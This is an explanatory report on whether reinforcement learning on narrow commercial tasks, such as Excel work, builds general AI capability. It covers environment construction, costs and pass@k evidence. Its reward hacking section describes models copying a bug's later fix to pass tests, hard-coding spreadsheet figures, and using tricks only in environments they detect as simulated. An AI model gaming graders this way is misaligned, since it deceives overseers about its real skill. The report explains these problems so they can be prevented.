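# Does Reinforcement Learning on Narrow Commercial Tasks Advance General AI Capability?

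## What the question asks and the terms needed to answer it

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since 2024, the companies that build large language models have greatly increased the computing power they use for RL. They began with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and moved on to work that customers pay for, such as editing spreadsheets, filing reports and updating sales records. People disagree about whether this training brings models closer to general intelligence or mainly makes them better at the jobs they practised, and so easier to sell.

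*Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a small public example of reinforcement learning on a narrow commercial task. The researchers trained an open model with four billion parameters on 5,928 Excel tasks drawn from requests for help on an online forum. Each task had a written instruction, one or more starting workbooks and a correct finished workbook, which a coding agent had built from the solutions in the forum thread. The model worked in Microsoft Excel itself and earned a reward only if every cell in the specified region matched the finished workbook.

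After 60 steps of RL training, the model solved 23.4% of the problems in SpreadsheetBench, a public test, compared with 12.0% for the original model. Better instructions and a set of spreadsheet tools had already raised the score to 19.3% before RL began, so RL added 4.1 of the 11.4 points gained. On a second test, made of professional exercises, the score rose from 8.4% to 17.2%. Scores on finance exercises rose most, while real estate stayed at 1.1%.

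The model has improved at spreadsheet work but is still poor at it. The professional exercises differed from the forum requests, so some of the skill extended beyond the training set, but both tests consist of spreadsheets. To count as more generally capable, the model would have to improve at work without spreadsheets, such as debugging a program or summarising a contract, or learn an unfamiliar accounting package from fewer examples than before. Early in training, 21.3% of its attempts contained the phrase "I'm really stuck"; after 50 steps, 0.8% did, and the model more often proposed an alternative plan. This change might carry over to many kinds of work, or it might appear only in Excel.

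### The stages of training

Developers apply RL late in a model's training, after pre-training and mid-training. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, across trillions of tokens. Mid-training uses a smaller set of selected data, often including worked examples of the skills the developer wants. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term "mid-training" to a reported OpenAI job description from mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it still lacks a standard definition. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the stage's purpose as strengthening chosen abilities, such as mathematics and coding, while preserving the model's basic competence.

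Everything after pretraining is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates examples of good answers or actions, and ends with RL. RL gives the model a score instead of examples, so the model can settle on methods that nobody demonstrated.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of these stages for a family of open models. Pre-training used about 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-training 100 billion. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), all of post-training used 45 billion, less than 1% of the pre-training figure. Post-training took a larger share of the time than of the data. For the larger model, it took about nine days, while the earlier stages, including a short one on long documents, took about 47. The developers then continued their best RL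 run for another 21 days on fewer processors and got a stronger model. RL can therefore use relatively little data and still take weeks of computing.

In the RL stage, the environment is the simulated setting in which the model acts, including the actions it can take. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of an Excel clone. A training task in that environment consists of a prompt, such as a request for a pivot table of revenue by region, and a grader, the program or model that scores the result. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In a simple rollout from *Spreadsheet-RL*, the model checks that an address matches in two sheets, copies a value from one to the other, and reopens the workbook to confirm the edit.

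Graders differ in what they reward. The one that Chi and colleagues used was all-or-nothing. *SheetAlign* (2026), a later spreadsheet project, gives partial credit by testing the model's program on several versions of a workbook and computing

$$R_{\text{task}} = 0.75\,S + 0.25\,H,$$

where $S$ is the average correctness across the versions and $H$ equals 1 only if every version is correct. A program that gets three of four workbooks right, and scores nothing on the fourth, earns about 0.56 instead of zero. Both projects use verifiable rewards, meaning scores from checks that run automatically.

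The training stages also share data. Barber and Denain report that laboratories reuse successful rollouts as examples in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning. A model can therefore learn a commercial skill at several stages, and a gain that appears to come from RL may have begun at an earlier one.

### Two definitions of general intelligence

Researchers who ask whether a model has become more general use at least two measures. One is the breadth of tasks a system can perform. OpenAI's charter uses this measure when it defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under such a definition, every useful skill added to a model counts as progress, however much training the skill required.

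Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The measure takes account of what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it had met before. He argues that skill alone can mislead, because developers with unlimited training data can make a system as skilled as they like. A person's skill at chess is evidence of a wider ability to learn, because they had to learn the game, but a chess program's skill may instead reflect the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet does allow that task performance is the right measure when a system's whole purpose is to do the task as specified, which is the case for much commercial software.

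The same result can satisfy one definition and fail the other. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reran a test of 690 workplace tasks on which the best agent of March 2024, GPT-4, had completed 43%. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 98%, and the share of tasks with harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, had fallen from 26% to 1.9%. This is a large advance in breadth, but it shows little under Chollet's definition until we know how much the model had practiced on similar tasks. Conversely, a system that had no office skills but could master any office program in an afternoon would satisfy Chollet's definition and still fail this test if it took it before practicing.

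Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several definitions of AGI to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a performance-based definition, but not under definitions based on skill acquisition or human psychological testing. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The individual verdicts may not hold today, since the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and a single author did the scoring, but the disagreement between definitions does not depend on them.

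A more basic objection is that humans, the standard behind many of these definitions, are not general either. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that evolution fitted people to a narrow set of tasks important for survival, and that people seem general only because they cannot see their blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen is excellent at chess by human standards but weak compared with an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

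Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no single learning method works best on every problem. The theorem counts against a literal reading of "general", but it has much less bearing on the question about spreadsheets. It averages over every conceivable problem, and most of those have no pattern to learn, while human work is full of shared patterns. How much training on one part of that work helps with another, if at all, is an empirical question. They would judge AI by how fast it adapts to new tasks and how many it can learn.

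A workable definition of general capability is the ability to perform or quickly learn a wide range of tasks, including tasks the system was not trained on. Breadth and learning speed both count as evidence of general capability, but they need to be measured separately.

### Commercial viability

A product is commercially viable if it earns enough revenue to cover its operating costs and the cost of the capital invested in it. It does not have to be general. A company might train a model to reconcile invoices, sell it to accounting departments and earn a good return, even if the model was useless for anything else.

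General capability also doesn't guarantee a profit. A model that could learn almost any job might cost more to run than the workers it replaced, or rivals might match it within months and force down its price. This kind of competition is already visible in office work. *WorkBench Revisited* found that models with freely downloadable weights had drastically lowered the cost of a level of performance that only proprietary systems used to reach. Customers benefited, but the companies that reached that level first lost some of their power to charge for it.

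### Three routes from commercial training to general capability

Training meant to serve customers could still produce general capability as a by-product. The most direct way is transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of tasks the model was not trained on. For example, a model that learns to verify its edits in Excel might start verifying its claims in a legal memo. If transfer is strong, scores should rise on tasks far from the training subject, and each new field should need fewer training tasks than the one before. Gains only on spreadsheet tasks would be evidence against strong transfer.

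Task-by-task coverage can make a model broad without any transfer, because developers train each valuable skill directly. The model would probably be uneven, strong where someone has built training tasks and weak elsewhere, and costs would grow with the number of skills. Coverage could eventually satisfy a definition based on breadth, but not Chollet's, since each skill would still need its own training. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) takes the laboratories' reliance on such training as a sign that their models still learn poorly on the job.

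The remaining route is automated AI research. Models trained to write code might become good enough at research to discover better learning methods, and those methods might produce a more general system. The coding model itself could stay fairly narrow, but research should speed up, with broad improvements appearing in later models. Training on spreadsheet tasks would contribute little to this route apart from revenue to pay for the research.

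A company can pursue all three at once, so its spending is a poor guide to which of them it expects to succeed.

### From competition mathematics to office work

Developers were already using RL to fit chatbots' replies to human preferences when OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. OpenAI had used RL to train the new model on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and it learned to reason at length before replying. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of problems at the first attempt on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. It also beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that includes law and history. This looks like transfer from mathematics and coding to other subjects, but o1 and GPT-4o are different models, so RL may not explain all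 of the gap. Human raters did not prefer the preview version of o1 on some ordinary language tasks.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and described its training openly. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner comparison because it follows one model through its training. A version called R1-Zero went from pre-training to RL without supervised fine-tuning, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model remained limited at writing and at answering open-ended factual questions, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the narrow focus of the RL.

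DeepSeek trained R1 itself by alternating supervised fine-tuning and RL. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first fine-tuned the model on thousands of conversational examples, then applied RL, fine-tuned it again on both reasoning and non-reasoning data, and finished with a second round of RL. The first round of RL, which focused on reasoning, raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, but raised AlpacaEval, a test of how well answers please users, only from 50.1% to 55.8%. The final round, which included general requests, raised AlpacaEval from 62.1% to 87.6% and hardly changed AIME.

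Other developers followed, and by the end of 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described RL with verifiable rewards as the new major stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). Developers had also begun to use it on a wider range of tasks. OpenAI trained Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports, on browsing and programming tasks with the same RL methods as o1. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* interprets this as practice on the separate steps of a long job, which are then combined through prompting and longer running time, and doubts that the model learned from the quality of whole reports.

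Environments for office software came next. Barber and Denain found that coding was still a major source of demand for environments, but that enterprise workflows, such as expense reports and customer records, had become a major growth area, with most tasks priced between $200 and $2,000. By October 2026 there was enough research on agents that do office work for *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) to survey it as a field. The survey covers agents that must produce an updated workbook, a report and matching business records. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that office work appeals to the laboratories because they look for tasks that are both valuable and quantifiable.

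## How a marketable task is turned into training

Building a table of revenue by region meets both of the laboratories' requirements. Sales and finance departments build such tables all the time, so the skill has buyers, and a program can check a finished table against the correct figures. But before a model can practise, someone has to build a copy of Excel, fill it with believable data, write the request and the grader, and find the right level of difficulty.

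### Choosing the task

Laboratories often choose tasks by working backwards from a test. One such test is GDPval, OpenAI's set of more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, in which experts compare a model's work with a human professional's. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, see it as part of a shift from measuring abstract intelligence to measuring practical usefulness. Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a large supplier of training tasks. In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he says that customers want to lead a particular leaderboard, and that Mercor sets prices partly by what this is worth to them.

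Buying tasks to climb a leaderboard may only inflate the score. In TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (roughly, "Who writes, sells and marks the exam questions for large models?"), Yunzhong He, a researcher at the data company Scale AI, says this can happen when a supplier mass-produces tasks that resemble the test. Yiyou Sun, a Berkeley researcher who helped build a test of professional work, is less worried, arguing in the same interview that practising for a test makes the model more useful if the test consists of useful work. Both points apply to the revenue table. Training on varied workbooks should make the model more useful to an accountant, while training on near copies of the test's workbooks may improve only its test score.

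He also sees demand moving from coding towards office work, as Barber and Denain's interviewees did in January 2026. One of them thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking, and another said mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other skills.

### Building the environment

Foody divides an environment into apps, worlds and tasks. The app here is the copy of Excel, which the model operates by clicking on the screen or sending commands. The world is the material inside it, such as a sales workbook and an email explaining that the Lisbon office now belongs to a different region. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks.

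The price of the app depends on how faithful the copy is. Kourabi and Patel put simple website copies at about $20,000 each and report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for users. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the workplace messaging program Slack. If each copy is used for 300 tasks, the complex one adds $1,000 to the cost of each task and the simple one adds about $67. Cheap copies can still be a bad purchase, however. A laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many suppliers use AI to throw together buggy websites that are useless for training.

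Some suppliers get realistic data from real companies. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) describes OOAK, a Paris firm that licenses emails, chats and project files, typically from companies with 50 to 500 employees, for $50,000 to $1 million a deal. Its software replaces each person's name with one substitute used throughout, so a reader can still follow a decision from an email to a project ticket. Staff then look for remaining personal details, and the company that supplied the records must approve their release. The records also show how the work turned out, which gives a grader something to check. For example, OOAK can link an inventory order to evidence that the goods reached the warehouse.

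Programming tasks are easier to mass-produce because public code repositories already contain most of the ingredients. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that starts with about 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. It keeps changes that solve a described problem and come with tests, then runs the tests before and after the original programmer's fix. A task is valid only if at least one test fails before the fix, every failing test passes afterwards, and the fix breaks nothing that worked before. Just under 5% of the changes, 21,336 in all, pass this filtering. Spreadsheets rarely come with tests, so people usually have to write the checks for office work.

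### Writing the task and the grader

For a task such as making a revenue table, an expert writes the request and produces a correct table, and a grader compares the model's output with it. A slide deck or legal memo has no single correct version, so the expert writes a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer must meet. This is like a professor writing a marking scheme for a teaching assistant. Because the expert has already done the hard thinking, a weaker model can use the rubric to score a stronger one. Many office tasks need both methods. For example, a program checks whether the model updated the right database entry, and a second model applies the rubric to the accompanying report.

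Expert time makes up much of the price. For one of Mercor's legal environments, lawyers from large firms wrote up a scenario from a past project, outlined all its emails and files, and wrote questions, such as what an oil tanker company's maximum liability was. Foody gives the example of a task that takes ten hours at $150 an hour and so costs $1,500 before Mercor adds its margin.

Foody argues that people must write these tasks because a model asked to list its own mistakes might get half of them wrong, which is too much noise for training. He allows exceptions for some programming tasks and for weaker models learning from stronger ones. He sells expert labour, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Kourabi and Patel report that a few companies are trying to have models write rubrics, although in January 2026 the laboratories still mainly used human-made data. Chi and colleagues combined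 human and model work in their spreadsheet tasks, using a coding agent to build the finished workbooks from solutions that people had already posted.

### Setting the difficulty

The laboratory then has the model attempt the task many times. A common RL algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others in its group. In the version that *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) uses, the advantage of attempt $j$ in a group of $G$ is

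$$\hat{A}_j = r_j - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} r_k,$$

where $r_j$ is the attempt's score. Suppose the model tries to build the revenue table 16 times and succeeds twice. The average score is 0.125, so each success has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure −0.125. The algorithm makes the choices in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the others slightly less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

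Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a pass rate of 2.5%, a group of 16 rollouts has a one-in-three chance of containing a success, a group of 64 has an 80% chance, and a group of 128 has a 96% chance. Foody similarly considers the best training tasks to be those a model fails at pass@1 but solves at pass@16, where pass@k is the share of tasks the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model never solves a task, the task may be impossible, and a supplier can check by asking a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer.

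A good set of tasks covers a range of difficulty. One interviewee suggested including some tasks with a pass rate of 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%, because the impossible ones can become learnable as the model improves on the rest. This works only if skills carry over at least to similar, harder tasks, such as from simple revenue tables to complicated ones, which is why another interviewee advised building tasks that share skills. Once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, the laboratory might retire it. The model could still learn from it, but harder tasks make better use of the computing power.

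### Reward hacking

A model reward hacks when it gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried about reward hacking more than any other quality problem, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

In one programming example, a supplier takes a repository as it stood just before a programmer fixed a bug, asks the model to fix the bug, and grades the result with the project's tests. If the supplier has copied the repository's whole history, including the later fix, the model can find and copy that fix and pass every test without working out what was wrong. Suppose that in 64 rollouts, one attempt solves the bug by debugging and three copy the fix. All four score 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage, and copying gets three times as much reinforcement as debugging. After a few rounds of training, the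 model may hardly debug at all.

A model that raises its score by copying a bug's later fix has not learned a skill that a customer would pay for, because the customer's unsolved bug has no fix to copy. Nor has it learned one that might help with other work. A task that asks for a revenue table has a similar weakness. If the grader checks only the final numbers, it will accept a model that types them in by hand, and the table will be wrong as soon as the sales data change. *SheetAlign* prevents this by testing a program on several versions of a workbook, which requires preparing more workbooks.

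Suppliers can delete the repository's later history and block web searches, but each fix covers only the tricks someone has noticed. Mercor runs about ten attempts at a task, then has reviewers and AI agents check whether the scores match the quality of the work. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of the coding company Cursor says that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks there that it does not use with real customers. Cursor therefore makes its environments as much like a user's computer as it can.

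### What a billion dollars buys

Barber and Denain put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare exceptions such as complex software engineering tasks at $20,000. Foody gives a range of $50 to $10,000, with $2,000 as an example for legal work. Exclusive rights cost about four to five times as much as a licence that lets the supplier also sell to other laboratories.

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) calculates how many environments a large AI company could buy for $1 billion, about a twentieth of what such a company might spend in a year. Each environment here amounts to a single task with its setting. The company could buy 10 million environments at $100 each, roughly the cost of an hour of a software engineer's time, 1 million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000.

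Training on the tasks costs money too. Mechanize, a company that builds software engineering environments, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during RL, a figure that Barber and Denain cite. Adding it changes the budget:

| Price per environment | Number for $1 billion | Additional compute bill | Number if $1 billion must also cover compute |
|---|---|---|---|
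| $100 | 10,000,000 | $24 billion | 400,000 |
| $1,000 | 1,000,000 | $2.4 billion | about 294,000 |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | $240 million | about 81,000 |

The compute bill for the cheapest environments would exceed OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute for all of 2026, which Barber and Denain put at roughly $19 billion. When the budget must also cover compute, paying $1,000 per task instead of $100 reduces the number of tasks by only about a quarter. The more expensive task is the better purchase if the model learns at least 36% more from it.

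This result depends heavily on the compute estimate. Redwood Research's own guess is that compute for a hard programming task costs $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. At the low end, compute costs little compared with the tasks unless the tasks are very cheap. Foody reports a case in between, in which Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open model, on 1,800 professional tasks with about $500,000 of compute, or some $280 per task. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the compute. Compute costs more for larger models and longer rollouts, and the laboratory pays for it again whenever it trains a new model on tasks it has already bought.

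### The suppliers' revenue

*A Stargate for Data*, by the blogger willdepue, estimates that suppliers take in roughly $7 billion a year for training data of all kinds, excluding what laboratories produce themselves. No comparable total exists for environments alone. The closest figure comes from a report, cited by Barber and Denain, that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in the year starting September 2025.

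Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from developers of large models, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts it hires. Foody has said that some frontier laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, one such customer would pay $100 million a month, about as much as Mercor's average monthly revenue from all its customers. Bulk orders are therefore probably much cheaper per task, or less common, than Foody's examples suggest.

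Investors expect the market to grow. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced in November that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Earlier that year, Mercor had bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. OOAK grew from three employees in June to about 30 by December, when it reported annualized revenue of $100 million, based on only two months of sales. Chinese laboratories also buy from American suppliers. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest laboratories spend about $500 million a year with these suppliers, though that figure covers more than reinforcement learning environments.

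Shao points out that the better a model carries skills over to similar tasks, the fewer examples of those tasks a laboratory may have to buy, which is a risk to these businesses. Heavy buying is consistent with weak transfer, but laboratories might also buy heavily because each task teaches the model a lot.

### Keeping the skill in a specialist model

Once a model has learned to build revenue tables, the developer can sell it as a specialist. Cursor does this for programming with Composer, a model that works inside Cursor's code editor. Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, compares a model to a storage drive with limited space. Cursor cares only about software engineering in its own product, so it tries to use the whole drive for that. He says Composer costs about a tenth as much as Anthropic's Opus and other coding models.

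Cursor started with Kimi 2.5, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. It first did extensive mid-training on code so the model would learn software libraries and common patterns, then used RL to train it to use Cursor's tools and write code that works. Cursor buys nothing from environment suppliers because GitHub provides plenty of code and Cursor's own product serves as the environment. It also updates the model every few hours based on signs of whether users were happy with the results. These updates work only if the model is already good, because people won't use a bad one long enough to provide useful feedback.

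Sonya Huang, the Sequoia investor who interviewed Cassano, objected that larger general models had previously overtaken small specialised coding models, even at coding. Cassano replied that the large models had also trained on a great deal of code, so they were partly specialised too. Composer's training was also only partly narrow, since it began with a general model that another company had paid to pre-train. It shows that a company can turn a general model into a narrow product, which can be much cheaper to run.

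### Merging specialists into a general model

A laboratory that sells one model for everything has to bring its separately trained skills together. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company does this. DeepSeek trains a separate expert for each target area, such as mathematics, coding or work as an agent, using supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. It then combines the experts by on-policy distillation, a form of distillation in which the student model writes its own answers and the experts act as teachers. Training reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence between student $S$ and teacher $T$,

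$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\left[\log \pi_S(y) - \log \pi_T(y)\right],$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that a model gives to answer $y$. The value is high when the student often produces answers that the teacher finds unlikely. If the student types in the revenue totals by hand and a spreadsheet expert would almost always insert a pivot table, training shifts the student towards the pivot table. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas ordinary RL might give it one score for the whole attempt.

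*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports that mixing very different reasoning and agent tasks can cause conflicts during training and keep the model from learning all it could from each. Rather than train one model on everything at once, which would be simpler, its developers trained one specialist for reasoning and another for agent work, then distilled both into the released model. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) notes, however, that specialists improve mainly at their target skill and may lose others.

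This makes a merged model's breadth hard to interpret. If the model is good at both spreadsheets and contracts, it may have learned each skill from a separate expert, in which case its breadth doesn't show whether spreadsheet training helps with contracts. To find out, a researcher would have to test the spreadsheet expert on contracts before the merger.

Developers can merge the experts by averaging their weights without any further training, but *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) says that this often gives disappointing results. On-policy distillation takes a lot of compute for long office tasks, because the student model has to work through each one afresh. The paper's method instead trains the student on rollouts already recorded from the experts.

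Laboratories also reuse old rollouts in mid-training. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI pools data from its different training programmes for this purpose, and that Meta used recorded attempts from earlier RL runs in the mid-training of a coding model. A successful attempt at the revenue table can therefore help train later models after the laboratory has retired the task.

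## What a round of reinforcement learning changes in a model

A round of reinforcement learning (RL) starts with a batch of tasks and ends with a small change to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how likely it is to choose each next token. After hundreds of rounds, a model that seldom built a correct revenue table may build one almost every time. Researchers disagree about whether such a model has gained a new ability or only become reliable at something it could already do. If RL could only make existing abilities reliable, new abilities would have to come from the other stages of training.

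### One round, step by step

The previous section showed a simplified form of GRPO, in which an attempt's advantage is its score minus its group's average. Attempts at the same task differ because chance plays a part in the model's choice of tokens. The full algorithm also divides by the spread of the scores, so the advantage of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \delta}, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

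Here $r_i$ is the attempt's score, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model tries to build the revenue table eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If only one of the eight attempts succeeded, its advantage would be +2.65, whereas if seven succeeded, each would have an advantage of +0.38.

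The algorithm then adjusts the weights. For each token in an attempt, let $\rho$ be the token's probability under the adjusted weights divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. The adjustment aims to increase

$$\min\left(\rho \hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\right),$$

where "clip" holds $\rho$ between two limits. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, set the limits at 0.8 and 1.4. The formula then gives no further credit once a token in a successful attempt has gone from a 10% chance to 14%, or once a token in a failed attempt has dropped from 10% to 8%. This keeps one lucky group from changing the model too much. Many versions also subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from a reference model, usually a copy saved before RL began.

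Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage because the grader scores only the result. If a successful attempt opened the wrong sheet before finding the right one, training makes that mistake more likely too. The model learns to avoid such mistakes only over many groups of attempts, because they appear more often in failures than in successes.

### Tasks that teach nothing

As in the simplified form, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed, because every score equals the group's mean. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls these zero-advantage groups.

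When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. With eight attempts, a task the model solves 25% of the time produces a useless group of failures about one time in ten. At a 1% success rate, this happens 92% of the time. Easy tasks have the opposite problem, since a model with a 95% success rate passes all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. NVIDIA's researchers dropped both kinds of group during training, which sped up improvement. Dropping them doesn't help the model with the tasks it always fails, which are the ones that would extend its abilities.

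If the grader gives partial credit, the model can learn from some of these tasks before it has ever fully succeeded at them. Suppose that, out of eight attempts at a spreadsheet program, one works on three of four test workbooks and scores 0.56 under the *SheetAlign* formula, while the rest score 0. The best attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single perfect attempt among seven failures would get, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores.

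### What a model can do in many attempts

Researchers use pass@k to separate what a model can do from what it does reliably. They usually generate $n$ attempts at each task, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all incorrect. The model's score is the average of the result over all tasks.

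Suppose a base model (the model before RL) solves each of ten tasks 5% of the time. After RL, it solves seven of them 90% of the time and never solves the other three.

| Attempts per task ($k$) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 70% |

A customer who wants one finished spreadsheet would much prefer the trained model. The base model's near-perfect score at 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can pick out the correct attempt, for instance by running a program's tests. But the trained model can no longer solve three of the tasks, and further RL with an all-or-nothing grader cannot teach it to solve them again, because all its attempts at them will fail.

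### Evidence that RL mainly improves reliability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same crossing in real models. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

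They also ran their own training, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and testing it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
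| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps. After that, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones, and pass@256 on the new ones fell by more than 4 points. At 128 problems per step, the run went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from training on a small set of problems for too long.

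A model that makes hundreds of attempts might reach the right number by luck. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school-level problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had sound reasoning. The programming results showed the same crossing, and guessing is much less likely to succeed there because a program must pass every test. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

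Distillation had a different effect from RL. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its own base model whether the models were given few attempts or many. R1's solutions could include ones that the smaller model would hardly ever have produced itself, whereas RL can only reinforce what the model produces.

RL also left much of the possible gain in reliability unachieved. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. DAPO, the one that filters out zero-advantage groups, did slightly better at pass@1 but needed three to six times as many attempts per batch.

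### Longer and more varied training

The models that Yue and colleagues examined had each been trained with reinforcement learning on one kind of task. ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, trained a small model for longer on a wider mix. Liu and colleagues describe a model in this series that began as a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its reinforcement learning used about 136,000 problems: 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 in science, 24,000 in programming and 10,000 that tested whether it followed instructions. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours over eight consecutive runs.

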